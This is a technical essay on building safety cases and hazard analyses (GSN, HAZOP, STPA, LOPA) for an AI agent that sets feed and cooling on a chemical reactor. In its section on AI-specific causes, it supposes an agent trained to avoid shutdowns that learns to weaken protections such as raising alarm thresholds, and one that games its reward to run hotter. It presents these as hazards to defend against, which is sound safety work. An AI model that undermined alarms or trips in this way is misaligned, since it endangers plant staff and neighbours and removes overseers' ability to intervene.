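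One way to reduce any risk that an AI agent adds is to switch it off and return to conventional control, but the owner then loses the energy saving. Unless the agent makes the reactor safer, an ALARP argument for keeping the agent on has to show that this lost saving is grossly disproportionate to the added risk. The supplier's efficiency figures therefore become part of the safety argument and need the same scrutiny as the rest.

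### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the trip valve will close when the reactor reaches 100 °C". Evidence establishes a fact, such as that the valve closed in each of the last twelve monthly tests. The argument is the reason to think the fact supports the claim. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces this scheme to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s called this reason a warrant. Here the warrant is that the tests reproduce the conditions of a real trip. If the maintenance team always tests the valve with no liquid flowing through it, the warrant is false even though the test record is accurate.

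ASEMS ranks three kinds of argument, from most to least preferred, by how far they go beyond their evidence. In a deductive argument, the conclusion is implicit in the evidence, as when a calculation shows that the cooling can carry away more heat than the reaction can produce. An inductive argument extrapolates from the evidence, such as predicting from twelve successful tests that the next real trip will succeed. A judgmental argument relies on expert opinion or custom, such as a shift manager's view that operators would notice a problem within two minutes. Most real cases need all three.

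Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation's main elements.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The SIS stops the feed at 100 °C |
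| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the sub-claims support the claim above them | Argue over each barrier in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Trip test records |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition or a limit on scope | Steady production only |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author relies on without supporting it | Cooling water keeps flowing |

A sixth element, the justification, records why the author chose a particular claim or strategy. Solid arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it and may not form loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. An assumption applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has deliberately left unsupported for now. The working group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, but readers can use the diagram to find where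 they disagree.

### An argument for the example reactor

This fragment covers one hazard, the reactor running above 100 °C with feed still flowing, and one accident, the runaway at 120 °C. A complete case would need a similar argument for every hazard on the owner's list.

The top claim is that the risk of a runaway is tolerable and ALARP while the agent sets the feed and cooling. Its context is steady production of one chemical with the approved version of the agent's model. The strategy is to trace how a bad pair of setpoints from the agent could drive the temperature towards 120 °C, addressing each barrier along the way and then the remaining risk.

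| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| G1. No pair of setpoints that the agent can send heats the reactor by more than 2 °C a minute | Heat calculations and plant tests that vary feed and cooling together | A1. The cooling water is no warmer than the design allows, and the pipes are free of scale |
| G2. In the five minutes between alarm and trip, an operator can stop the agent and correct both flows | Timed, unannounced drills on every shift | A2. The alarm does not use the reading that misled the agent |
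| G3. If the reactor reaches 100 °C, the SIS stops the feed and turns the cooling fully on in time to keep it below 120 °C | Trip tests with liquid flowing, a calculation of the peak temperature after a trip, and proof that the agent cannot write to the SIS | A3. The SIS shares no sensor or valve with ordinary control. A4. Cooling water keeps flowing |
| G4. The remaining risk is tolerable, and reducing it further would cost grossly too much | Left undeveloped: it needs failure rates and costs | |

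The other claims depend on G1. If some pair of settings heated the reactor at 4 °C a minute, the operator would have two and a half minutes between alarm and trip, and successful five-minute drills would not show that the operator could respond in time. The peak temperature in G3 needs particular care, because a calculation that assumes a constant 2 °C a minute would overstate the time left after the trip point.

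G2 and G3 back each other up. If the operator fails, the SIS can still prevent the runaway, and the operator may prevent it if the SIS fails. A basic GSN diagram doesn't show this, because it joins every sub-claim to the top claim in the same way. It can also leave out a shared weakness. The operator's correction and the trip both use cooling water, so a failed pump would undermine both claims, although shutting off the feed would still help. Writing down A4 lets a reviewer ask where the water comes from.

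Unlike the first three sub-claims, G4 depends on the agent's performance, because an agent with a worse model will need the operator and the SIS to intervene more often.

### "We can simply stop the AI"

Staff at the ENEOS Materials plant gave a much shorter safety argument. When Yokogawa, the supplier, asked them in a customer interview about letting AI control real equipment, they said that the plant had safety instrumentation and that if things went wrong "we can simply stop the AI". The company may well have a full analysis on file, but as an argument for the safety of the column, this answer depends on at least five premises.

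1. If the AI moves the two valves dangerously, an operator notices while there is still time to act.
2. That operator is free to stop the AI and willing to do so.
3. Stopping the AI leaves the valves in positions from which ordinary control can recover.
4. Ordinary control can then bring the column back to normal.
5. If any of this fails, the safety system makes the column safe, and no fault in the AI or its sensors can disable it.

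The staff's account gives mixed support for the first premise. They said the AI keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, so a large drift should be obvious on the screen. But they also said it sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of, so people will struggle to recognise a wrong move.

During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, which is relevant to the second premise. The calls show that these operators were watching the AI, which is reassuring, but also that they thought they needed permission to stop it. At the example reactor, with both settings wrong, the alarm sounds after five minutes. If the operator takes two minutes to understand it and is on the phone for two more, the temperature is 98 °C by the time the agent stops. Stopping the agent does not cool the reactor. Unless engineers have programmed a fallback,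 the control loops keep holding the last setpoints they received, and the operator has one minute to correct both before the trip.

That is a failure of the third premise, and neither ENEOS nor Yokogawa describes what the valves on the real column do when someone switches the AI off. On the fourth premise, staff said that a human cannot operate the two valves at the same time. Yet operators ran the column by hand before the AI was introduced, so manual control can evidently hold it steady. Only drills would show whether operators could also recover the column from an upset that the AI had already caused.

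If the fifth premise always held, it alone would keep people safe, and the off switch would mainly protect production. The premise requires an independent safety system, but the interview mentions safety instrumentation without saying whether it shares sensors with the AI. The Ministry of Defence tells suppliers to eliminate a hazard if they can, then to reduce the risk with engineering, and only then to rely on people. By that ranking, the staff's remark relies mainly on people, the weakest kind of protection.

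They also gave the model's reliability as 100%. A safety case would use that figure as evidence (no failures so far, over a stated period, for a stated version) for a claim about how often failures might occur.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) argued against a US regulatory regime built on them. The central objection is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a plant is safe look for evidence that it is, and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. In a later exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias, so a second reader may not help. Leveson preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience, arguing that a required process leaves nobody free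 to choose which facts to present.

Peter Ladkin, of Bielefeld University, asked in the same exchange why, if this bias is such a big problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the regulator don't suffer badly from it. The question doesn't settle much, because those engineers work to detailed standards, roughly as Leveson recommends. A better reply to her is that following a process also involves choices. A rule can require an owner to test an AI controller in a thousand scenarios, but someone still picks the scenarios. Prescriptive rules also need a history of accidents and near misses to draw on, and AI control of chemical plants has very little.

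Supporters of safety cases partly agree with their critics. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) that confirmation bias is a credible criticism, but reject the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), citing research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without any such bias.

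Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this statement bold in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regime, and Britain introduced offshore safety cases in response to the disastrous 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform.

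The most damaging example is the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod and everyone on board over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. In passages that Hawkins quotes, Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

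People have drawn opposite lessons from this. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, because they had created a "culture of paper safety" instead of actual safety. Hawkins points to Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. Both can be right, because a careful search for hazards might have found the danger, while a thick document that assumed the aircraft was safe gave people a reason to stop looking. At the reactor, the equivalent would be a file that records every successful trip test but doesn't show whether anyone ran one with hot cooling water.

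### Looking for reasons to doubt

Several newer methods try to counter the bias by making authors attack their own arguments. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, for example because the reactor still reached 120 °C after a trip test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If engineers ran all the trip tests in winter, the results may be accurate but provide little evidence of how the trip would perform in August.

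In Hawkins's method, the people writing a safety case pause after each level of the argument to look for serious challenges. They can respond to a challenge by showing that it is wrong, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for trusting a doubtful item, making sure that people operate the system as the argument assumes, or monitoring for signs of trouble. In the worked example, an insulin pump, the argument initially covers three hazards. Experience with other pumps then reveals a fourth, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, and the writers add a claim to address it.

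The same exercise changes the reactor's case. The owner could respond to the challenge that operators might phone for permission by giving them a written right to stop the agent and holding regular drills. Warm cooling water requires a design change, such as an automatic cap on the feed when the water is above a certain temperature. If the calculations describe the vessel as drawn and not as built, someone has to measure it. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of such challenges after the authors have answered them, so that a later reader can see which doubts they considered.

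Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby are stricter in Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. They want the support for each claim to be strong enough to establish it, with any gap recorded as a doubt. The author's aim is an argument in which every credible doubt has an answer and no new information that anyone can foresee would change the decision. They also judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. For evidence E and claim C, one measure is

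log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]

One claim might be that the ENEOS AI controls the column safely in hot weather. The first trial ran without trouble from 17 January to 21 February. This result would be expected if the claim were true, but also if the AI had a fault that appeared only in summer. The two probabilities are nearly equal and the logarithm of their ratio is close to zero, so the trial provides almost no evidence for the claim. The later test is much better evidence because it lasted almost a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. An author with confirmation bias would probably have counted both tests as support.

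The measure is more useful as a question to consider than as a source of exact numbers. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reviewed methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice.

People who write a safety case can only record the doubts that occur to them, so Hawkins adds review by people who did not write it and who may know of failures elsewhere. Under ASEMS, project teams should try to refute a safety case throughout the system's life, and "not safe enough" is a valid conclusion. These are sensible answers to Leveson, but there is little proof that they work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that organisations adopt safety cases because they look reasonable, without conclusive evidence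 of their benefit. The reactor's owner should therefore pay someone to look for flaws in the argument, and treat a review that finds none with suspicion.

### Extending the method to AI

The BIG in that title stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, link four arguments that other authors often make separately. The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. The system argument covers the whole installation, inside and outside its intended conditions. Below the system argument are two arguments about the models, one for models trained for a specific purpose and one for general-purpose models such as large language models.

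Most of the fragment above belongs to the example reactor's system argument. It leaves out a question from the ethical argument, which is whether some people bear risk without any benefit. Habli and colleagues want to rule out such arrangements. A family living beside the plant, for example, bears risk from the reactor but gains nothing from the owner's cheaper steam.

They show how the levels connect with a reinforcement-learning model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abrupt changes in dose can harm patients, and the original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers turned this hazard into a training requirement by adding a penalty for such changes, and the retrained model recommended them in 8% of cases. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the system argument would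 need another safeguard for the remaining cases.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for safety cases. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and provides patterns for four recurring difficulties: developers discover a model's abilities only after training, there may be no correct answer to test against, models keep changing, and someone has to choose a threshold of acceptable risk. The case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from an industrial control system such as one in a chemical plant.

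Some of these difficulties are milder at the reactor, where engineers can measure the temperature and tell whether the agent controlled it well. An owner who wants to compare the AI with manual operation might still be tempted to use the pattern for missing answers, which is an argument that a system is no worse than what it replaces. That comparison shows acceptable safety only if manual operation was acceptably safe. Templates also make it easier to treat a safety case as paperwork and fill in the boxes without thinking.

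*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) criticises the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its main criticism is that these cases focus on justifying the release of a finished model and pay too little attention to the choices that shaped it. The paper argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the argument for their safety. It also identifies a safety case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. Habli co-wrote both this critique and the BIG argument, so they are better read as one school's position than as independent support for each other.

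Feakins and colleagues also discuss accidents that could end civilisation. The severity of such an accident may seem infinite, and then even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem. It is hard to see how, since no finite cost would be disproportionate to an infinite benefit. A runaway at the reactor would be terrible but limited, so the owner can compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes.

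### The developer's case and the operator's case

The complaint about finished models is harder to act on for a plant owner who buys the AI from a supplier, because the owner cannot change how the supplier trained it. The owner and the supplier therefore have to make different arguments.

The developer can make an argument about the model. Suppose the developer shows that in simulation the agent keeps the reactor within 2 °C of its 80 °C target 99.9% of the time. Over a year of continuous running, the remaining 0.1% is nearly nine hours. The reactor could spend that time in about fifty ten-minute climbs from 80 °C to the trip point, or harmlessly at 83 °C. The developer's claim is consistent with both possibilities, so the operator has to distinguish between them in the safety case.

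A developer of a general-purpose model may have an even less relevant safety case. Evidence that a language model will not help anyone build a weapon is irrelevant to whether it chooses a safe cooling flow. Habli and colleagues distinguish upstream safety, which concerns what a model can do anywhere, from downstream safety, which concerns what it does in a particular place.

The operator makes the safety argument for the plant, but needs information that only the developer has, such as the conditions simulated, known failures and the exact version supplied. The Ministry of Defence requires a contractor who finds a hazard outside its own control to record it and tell the person responsible for the system's safety. Under such a rule, an AI supplier who learned that the agent behaved badly with warm cooling water would have to record and report this, even though the supplier doesn't control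 the water temperature.

Updates strain this arrangement the most. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may change a model without the system owner's control or knowledge, so that the safety case no longer describes the system in use. The owner can insist on a fixed version, and can also build the argument so that an update invalidates as little of it as possible. In the reactor's case, G1 to G3 rest on the plant's physical limits, the operator and the SIS, so they should still hold with a new model as long as its permissions stay the same. G4 would not hold, because nobody would yet know how often those barriers would be needed with the new model.

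## Identifying the hazards of an AI controller

The safety argument for the example reactor covered only one hazard. Someone has to list the others before anyone can argue about them, and a hazard that nobody thinks of probably gets no safeguard. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a safety case cannot reach a high level of assurance without a systematic method for finding hazards. Chemical engineers have used one such method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for about sixty years. It works well for pipes and vessels but less well for a controller that makes its own choices.

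### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP team brings together people who know the process, the control system and the daily running of the plant. A facilitator leads them through the drawings one section at a time, and they state the design intent of each section, such as "feed enters the reactor at the rate the recipe requires". They then combine guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", with process parameters, such as flow and temperature. Each combination is a possible deviation from the design intent, and the team discusses what could cause it and what would follow (Mocellin, 2022, *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*). The team also records the existing safeguards and any action it recommends. The international standard for the method is IEC 61882.

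Three rows for the example reactor might look like this.

| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More feed flow | The agent sends too high a setpoint, or the feed valve sticks open | The reactor heats by 0.5 °C a minute and trips after 40 minutes | Alarm at 90 °C, trip at 100 °C | Cap the feed setpoint in the basic process control system |
| Less cooling flow | The agent sends too low a setpoint, or the water pump fails | The same heating rate, but after a pump failure the trip cannot turn the cooling fully on | Alarm, and the part of the trip that stops the feed | Add a second water supply |
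| Reverse feed flow | The feed pump stops while the pressure in the reactor is higher than in the feed line | Reacting liquid enters a feed tank that has no cooling | None | Fit a non-return valve |

The second row casts doubt on the safety case's assumption that cooling water keeps flowing. The third row has nothing to do with the AI, since the agent doesn't control the feed pump, and a team that studied only the agent would have missed it.

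### Two wrong settings and no fault

Each row covers one deviation, with the rest of the plant operating as designed, so none covers an agent that sets the feed too high and the cooling too low at once. That combination cuts the operator's time between alarm and trip from 20 minutes to five. Elhosary (2024) lists among HAZOP's known limits that it focuses on single events rather than combinations and that it can overlook hazards that no guide word suggests.

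In a reactor, extra feed and weak cooling are more dangerous together than separately. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that as the temperature rises, a reaction's heat production increases exponentially while heat removal increases only linearly. Extra feed increases heat production and weak cooling reduces heat removal, so both add to the excess heat. That heat raises the temperature, which widens the gap between production and removal further.

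The team could add the combinations by hand. Applying "more" and "less" to two flows gives four single deviations and four pairs, and the pairs would take perhaps another hour. An agent that controlled 20 variables would have 40 single deviations, 760 pairs and 9,120 combinations of three. No meeting could review that many, so engineers would have to search them with a simulator.

A harder problem is that HAZOP looks for hazards in deviations from the design intent. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that the method assumes a system cannot cause an accident while it works as intended. If the design intent is that the feed follows the agent's setpoint, then a feed that follows a bad setpoint is not a deviation, and the sensor, network and valve are all working correctly. A careful facilitator could restate the intent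 as a range of safe flows, but somebody would first have to work out that range.

Plants without AI have had accidents in which the equipment worked as designed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) discusses the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a catalyst change and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. A protection system then closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. In Leveson's account, all the safety features worked as intended. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The choice of analysis method does not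 fully explain the accident, because designers and operators thought the reaction was impossible, and analysts using another method might have thought so too.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. It treats an accident as a loss of control over the plant, whether or not a part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

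The team first lists the losses that the plant's owner and other stakeholders will not accept. For the reactor, these could be injury or death (L-1), damage to the plant (L-2) and lost production (L-3). The team then lists hazards, which STPA defines as states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One hazard is "the reactor is above 100 °C with feed still flowing", which can lead to all three losses. The team leaves out "the temperature sensor fails" because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and starting from causes makes it easy to overlook other causes. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the feed must stop whenever the reactor is above 100 °C.

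In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram with each controller above the thing it controls. Command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. At the reactor, the operator is above the agent, the agent is above the basic process control system, and the valves and vessel are at the bottom. The SIS has a separate connection to the vessel. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a process model, its current picture of the plant. Drawing the diagram can already reveal a flaw. If no feedback arrow carries the cooling water temperature to the agent, the agent has no direct sign that the water is warmer in August and the same flow will remove less heat.

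The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The agent could produce all four types.

| Type | Unsafe control action by the agent | Result if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It does not raise the cooling setpoint when the cooling water is unusually warm | The reactor heats by 0.5 °C a minute and reaches 100 °C after 40 minutes |
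| Given wrongly | It lowers the cooling setpoint while the feed is above normal | The reactor heats by 2 °C a minute and reaches 100 °C after ten minutes |
| Wrong time or order | With the reactor at 95 °C, it raises the feed ten minutes before it raises the cooling | The temperature rises by 5 °C and reaches 100 °C |
| Wrong duration | It cuts the cooling to warm a reactor that has fallen to 70 °C, and keeps it low for an hour instead of 20 minutes | The temperature rises by 30 °C and reaches 100 °C |

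The SIS should stop the feed in all four cases. STPA still lists them because it is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the trip fails.

The second row contains the pair of errors that the HAZOP rows left out. Lowering the cooling is normal, but the condition after "while" makes it dangerous. STPA requires this context for every entry, which prompts the team to ask what else is happening in the plant, but somebody still has to think of the feed. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is logically plausible, since a command is either given or not, and a given command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But a complete set of types doesn't ensure that a team will find every dangerous context, which is the difficult part.

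Finally, the team writes causal scenarios, which the handbook calls loss scenarios. Some explain why the agent would send the bad command. For example, the agent may misjudge the feed flow, or its training may have rewarded it for saving water. Others explain why a good command has no effect, as when a request for full cooling reaches a jammed valve. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that every component in a control loop can operate properly and the system's state can still lead to an unsafe control action, as on the hot day at the reactor.

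### Comparing the two methods

The most favourable evidence for STPA comes from a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. Leveson describes a 2022 study of the system by Jamal and colleagues, who apparently include Leveson's co-author on the handbook. An experienced HAZOP team had examined the design before the plant started up and recommended 436 actions, but it missed that a seal gas valve had to close when another unit tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same design without knowing about the fire, and found the causes of the incident and the right corrections. It did so with less than half as many people, in less than half the time and with less knowledge of the plant.

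The study covers one system and one incident, and this account of it comes from Leveson, who invented STPA. She gives no count of the STPA team's findings, so it is unclear how many of the 436 actions that team would have missed. The researchers also chose a plant where an accident had already exposed a gap in the HAZOP, so the comparison was much more likely to show STPA finding something that HAZOP had missed than the reverse.

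Heikkilä and colleagues, at the Finnish research centre VTT, got a more even result when they compared STPA and HAZOP on a planned system of driverless container carriers that would share roads with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP. The two analyses took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, including commands that came late or in the wrong order. The comparison was qualitative, with no published counts. The teams had also exchanged some ideas while agreeing on what to analyse, which may have made their results more alike. Because the carriers were only a concept, nobody could check either list against real accidents.

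The similarity is less surprising given that HAZOP teams may choose their own guide words, and the standard's examples already include "early" and "late". Applied to the agent's cooling setpoint, "late" produces almost the same entry as STPA's third type. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail. The two methods gave similar results for a vehicle's collision avoidance system. These findings cast doubt on the handbook's claim that, in every evaluation, STPA found everything the older methods did and more. Heikkilä and colleagues note that the claim has no direct references. The handbook points only to workshop presentations.

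A good test would compare the causes each method predicts with the accidents that occur over a system's whole life. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) recommends such studies but notes that they are difficult to carry out. Practical differences also matter. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as easier to conduct and clearer to communicate. Heikkilä and colleagues found that STPA required a much deeper understanding of the method, and that its long text records made it hard to identify the most important problems.

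The reactor's owner would probably do best to use HAZOP for the vessel and pipework, and STPA for the agent and operator. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley et al., 2026) combined similar methods for a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. It used a HAZOP-style method for computer systems to find technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to find unsafe actions in the patient's and staff's interactions with the robot. Many of the hazards it identified involved no component failure and came from premature actions or from people misreading the robot's state.

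### Causes particular to AI

Neither method comes with a list of the ways a learned controller can fail, and some of these failures originate with the supplier. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards identified by an extended version, which also covers how developers build the system. The extended version took longer, and the comparison comes from the same paper that introduced it. The reactor's analysis should cover six causes. Some of them, especially bad readings and process changes, also affect conventional controllers.

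Some plant states are absent from the training data. If the simulator's cooling water never went above 25 °C and the river supplying the plant reaches 30 °C in July, nobody has seen what the agent does at that temperature. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) warn that critical failures can be hidden in states that training never explored, and that engineers cannot easily isolate a neural network's reasoning for a particular command. Their adaptation of STPA therefore relies partly on experiment. They divide the agent's task into phases, disturb the sensors, actuators and surroundings by increasing amounts, and record where the agent fails.

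Senczyszyn and colleagues use a delivery drone as their test case, with disturbances that include winds of up to 40 miles an hour and delayed sensor data. At the reactor, the phases could be raising, holding and lowering production, and the disturbances could be warm water, impure feed and late readings. The results would help define the operating envelope, the range of plant states in which the owner has shown operation to be safe. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee. A drone also differs greatly from a chemical plant.

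An objective can also reward throughput over safety margin. If the reactor's reward counted tonnes produced and water saved, with a penalty only above 90 °C, the agent could learn to run at 88 °C instead of 80 °C. It would be doing what its training rewarded, and no equipment would have failed. From 88 °C, with both settings wrong, the trip would come after six minutes instead of ten. The operator would still have five minutes between alarm and trip, but small fluctuations would keep setting off nuisance alarms.

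At 88 °C, the agent may know the state of the plant perfectly and still make an undesirable decision. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) recommends analysing such decisions separately, alongside a modified HAZOP to find errors in the system's picture of the world. At the reactor, that picture could become wrong or out of date if a technician switches the cooling loop to manual for maintenance and nobody tells the agent. The agent would keep sending cooling setpoints, assume they were taking effect, and raise the feed to match cooling that doesn't exist.

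Drift after a process change is slower. A new supplier's feed may be more reactive, or scale may build up on the cooling pipes, while the agent still uses the model it learned before the change. The untested catalyst at Moerdijk is an equivalent case from a conventional plant. Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a hazard analysis for early signs of rising risk. At the reactor, the owner could test each delivery of feed and reopen the analysis if the feed's composition had changed.

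When several agents share a site, they can interfere with each other. For example, a second agent might run the site's water pumps and try to save electricity. On a hot afternoon, when power is expensive, it could lower the water pressure just as the reactor's agent opens the cooling valve further. Each agent would be meeting its own objective, and an analysis of either one alone could easily miss the conflict. A control structure that included both agents would show them acting on the same flow of water.

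Finally, an agent may learn to weaken the plant's protections. If each shutdown reduces its reward, training favours any behaviour that leads to fewer shutdowns, including changing the alarms and trips. The reactor's agent cannot make such changes because it can write only two setpoints. An agent with authority over control logic could raise the alarm threshold from 90 °C to 98 °C. If the temperature were rising at 2 °C a minute, the operator would then have only one minute between the alarm and the trip.

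*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI and arrives at the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. For the reactor's owner, this would mean checking after every model update whether the new version could reach a protection that the old one could not.

### The hazard list beside a threat list

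Security staff studying the same reactor would start from attackers instead. They might list someone using a contractor's stolen login, falsifying a temperature reading or stealing the recipe. The two lists overlap less than one might expect.

| Event at the reactor | On the hazard list? | On the threat list? |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling water is warmer than any in the training data | Yes | No |
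| The reward favours output over margin | Yes | Only if someone tampered with the reward |
| The agent has a stale picture of the plant | Yes | Only if someone delayed or blocked the data |
| A new feed is more reactive | Yes | No |
| A second agent lowers the water pressure | Yes | No |
| An agent moves an alarm limit | Yes | Perhaps, as a permission to remove |
| An intruder sends two bad setpoints | The setpoints, but not the intruder | Yes |
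| An intruder falsifies the temperature reading and silences the alarm | Probably not | Yes |
| A thief copies the recipe | Only if the owner counts this as a loss | Yes |

The threat list omits the warm water, the new feed and the second agent because none of them requires an attack on the plant. A security team could protect the reactor against every threat on its list without considering how hot the river gets.

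The most serious omission from the hazard list is an intruder who falsifies a reading and silences an alarm at the same time. An attacker can do both deliberately, but a HAZOP team would see two separate faults and probably dismiss the combination as too unlikely. With the alarm silent and both setpoints wrong, the reactor would reach its trip point in ten minutes with no warning to the operator. STPA can include deliberate causes, and variants such as STPA-Sec add attackers explicitly, but a team that has never worked with security staff may not know which combinations of faults an intruder could cause.

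Some events look the same on both lists. Under the kind of slow attack Koelemij describes, the example reactor might run slightly warmer every week. A process engineer would suspect scale on the cooling pipes and order a cleaning, while a security analyst would check who had been changing the setpoints.

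## Estimating the risk from accidents and from attacks

The reactor's owner needs to know how often each accident might happen and whether the safeguards reduce its risk far enough, which a list of hazards does not show. For equipment failures and human mistakes, process engineers estimate how often a dangerous sequence will start and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. An AI controller changes some of the numbers in this calculation, and an attacker can make the multiplication itself invalid.

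### Failure targets for safety functions

IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety equipment, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Under IEC 61511, a team compares the risk of each accident with the risk the owner will tolerate, then uses protection layers to close the gap. The part of the gap that the safety instrumented system (SIS) must close becomes the target for a safety instrumented function, a set of sensors, logic and valves that responds to one hazard. The target determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), using the bands in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

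| Level | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Risk reduction factor (1/PFD) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example reactor's trip has a PFD of 0.005, so it fails on one demand in 200, which puts it in SIL 2. In the first edition of the process standard, IEC (2003) described single functions at SIL 4 as rare and told engineers who found they needed one to consider a safer process or more layers of protection. For functions that work continuously, SILs are based on dangerous failures per hour instead, and SIL 1 runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵.

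These probabilities cover only random failures, such as a valve that wears out. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If someone set the reactor's trip at 130 °C by mistake, it would act too late every time, however reliable its parts were. For systematic failures, the standards call for a "systematic capability", which engineers demonstrate by using the methods listed for each level (Ladkin, 2019, *IEC TR 63069*).

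### Multiplying the layers

The usual way to find the gap is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), written by some of the method's originators, they needed it partly as a defence against early standards in the mid-1990s. Those standards would have required new safety functions on systems that other safeguards already protected adequately. LOPA gives credit for the other safeguards:

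accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Process Improvement Institute (2011) lists four conditions that a safeguard must meet to be credited in a risk estimate. It must be independent of the initiating event and of the other protection layers. It must be big, fast and strong enough for the job. Staff must maintain it, and someone must have shown that it achieves the probability of failure on demand (PFD) claimed for it.

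The accident at the reactor is a burst vessel. The initiating event is a control failure that overheats the reactor, assumed to happen 0.1 times a year. The protection layers are the operator's response to the alarm (PFD 0.1), the SIS (0.005) and the relief valve (0.01). The owner tolerates a burst frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000 years.

| Layers that earn credit | Calculation | Bursts a year | Compared with the tolerable frequency |
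|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 times lower |
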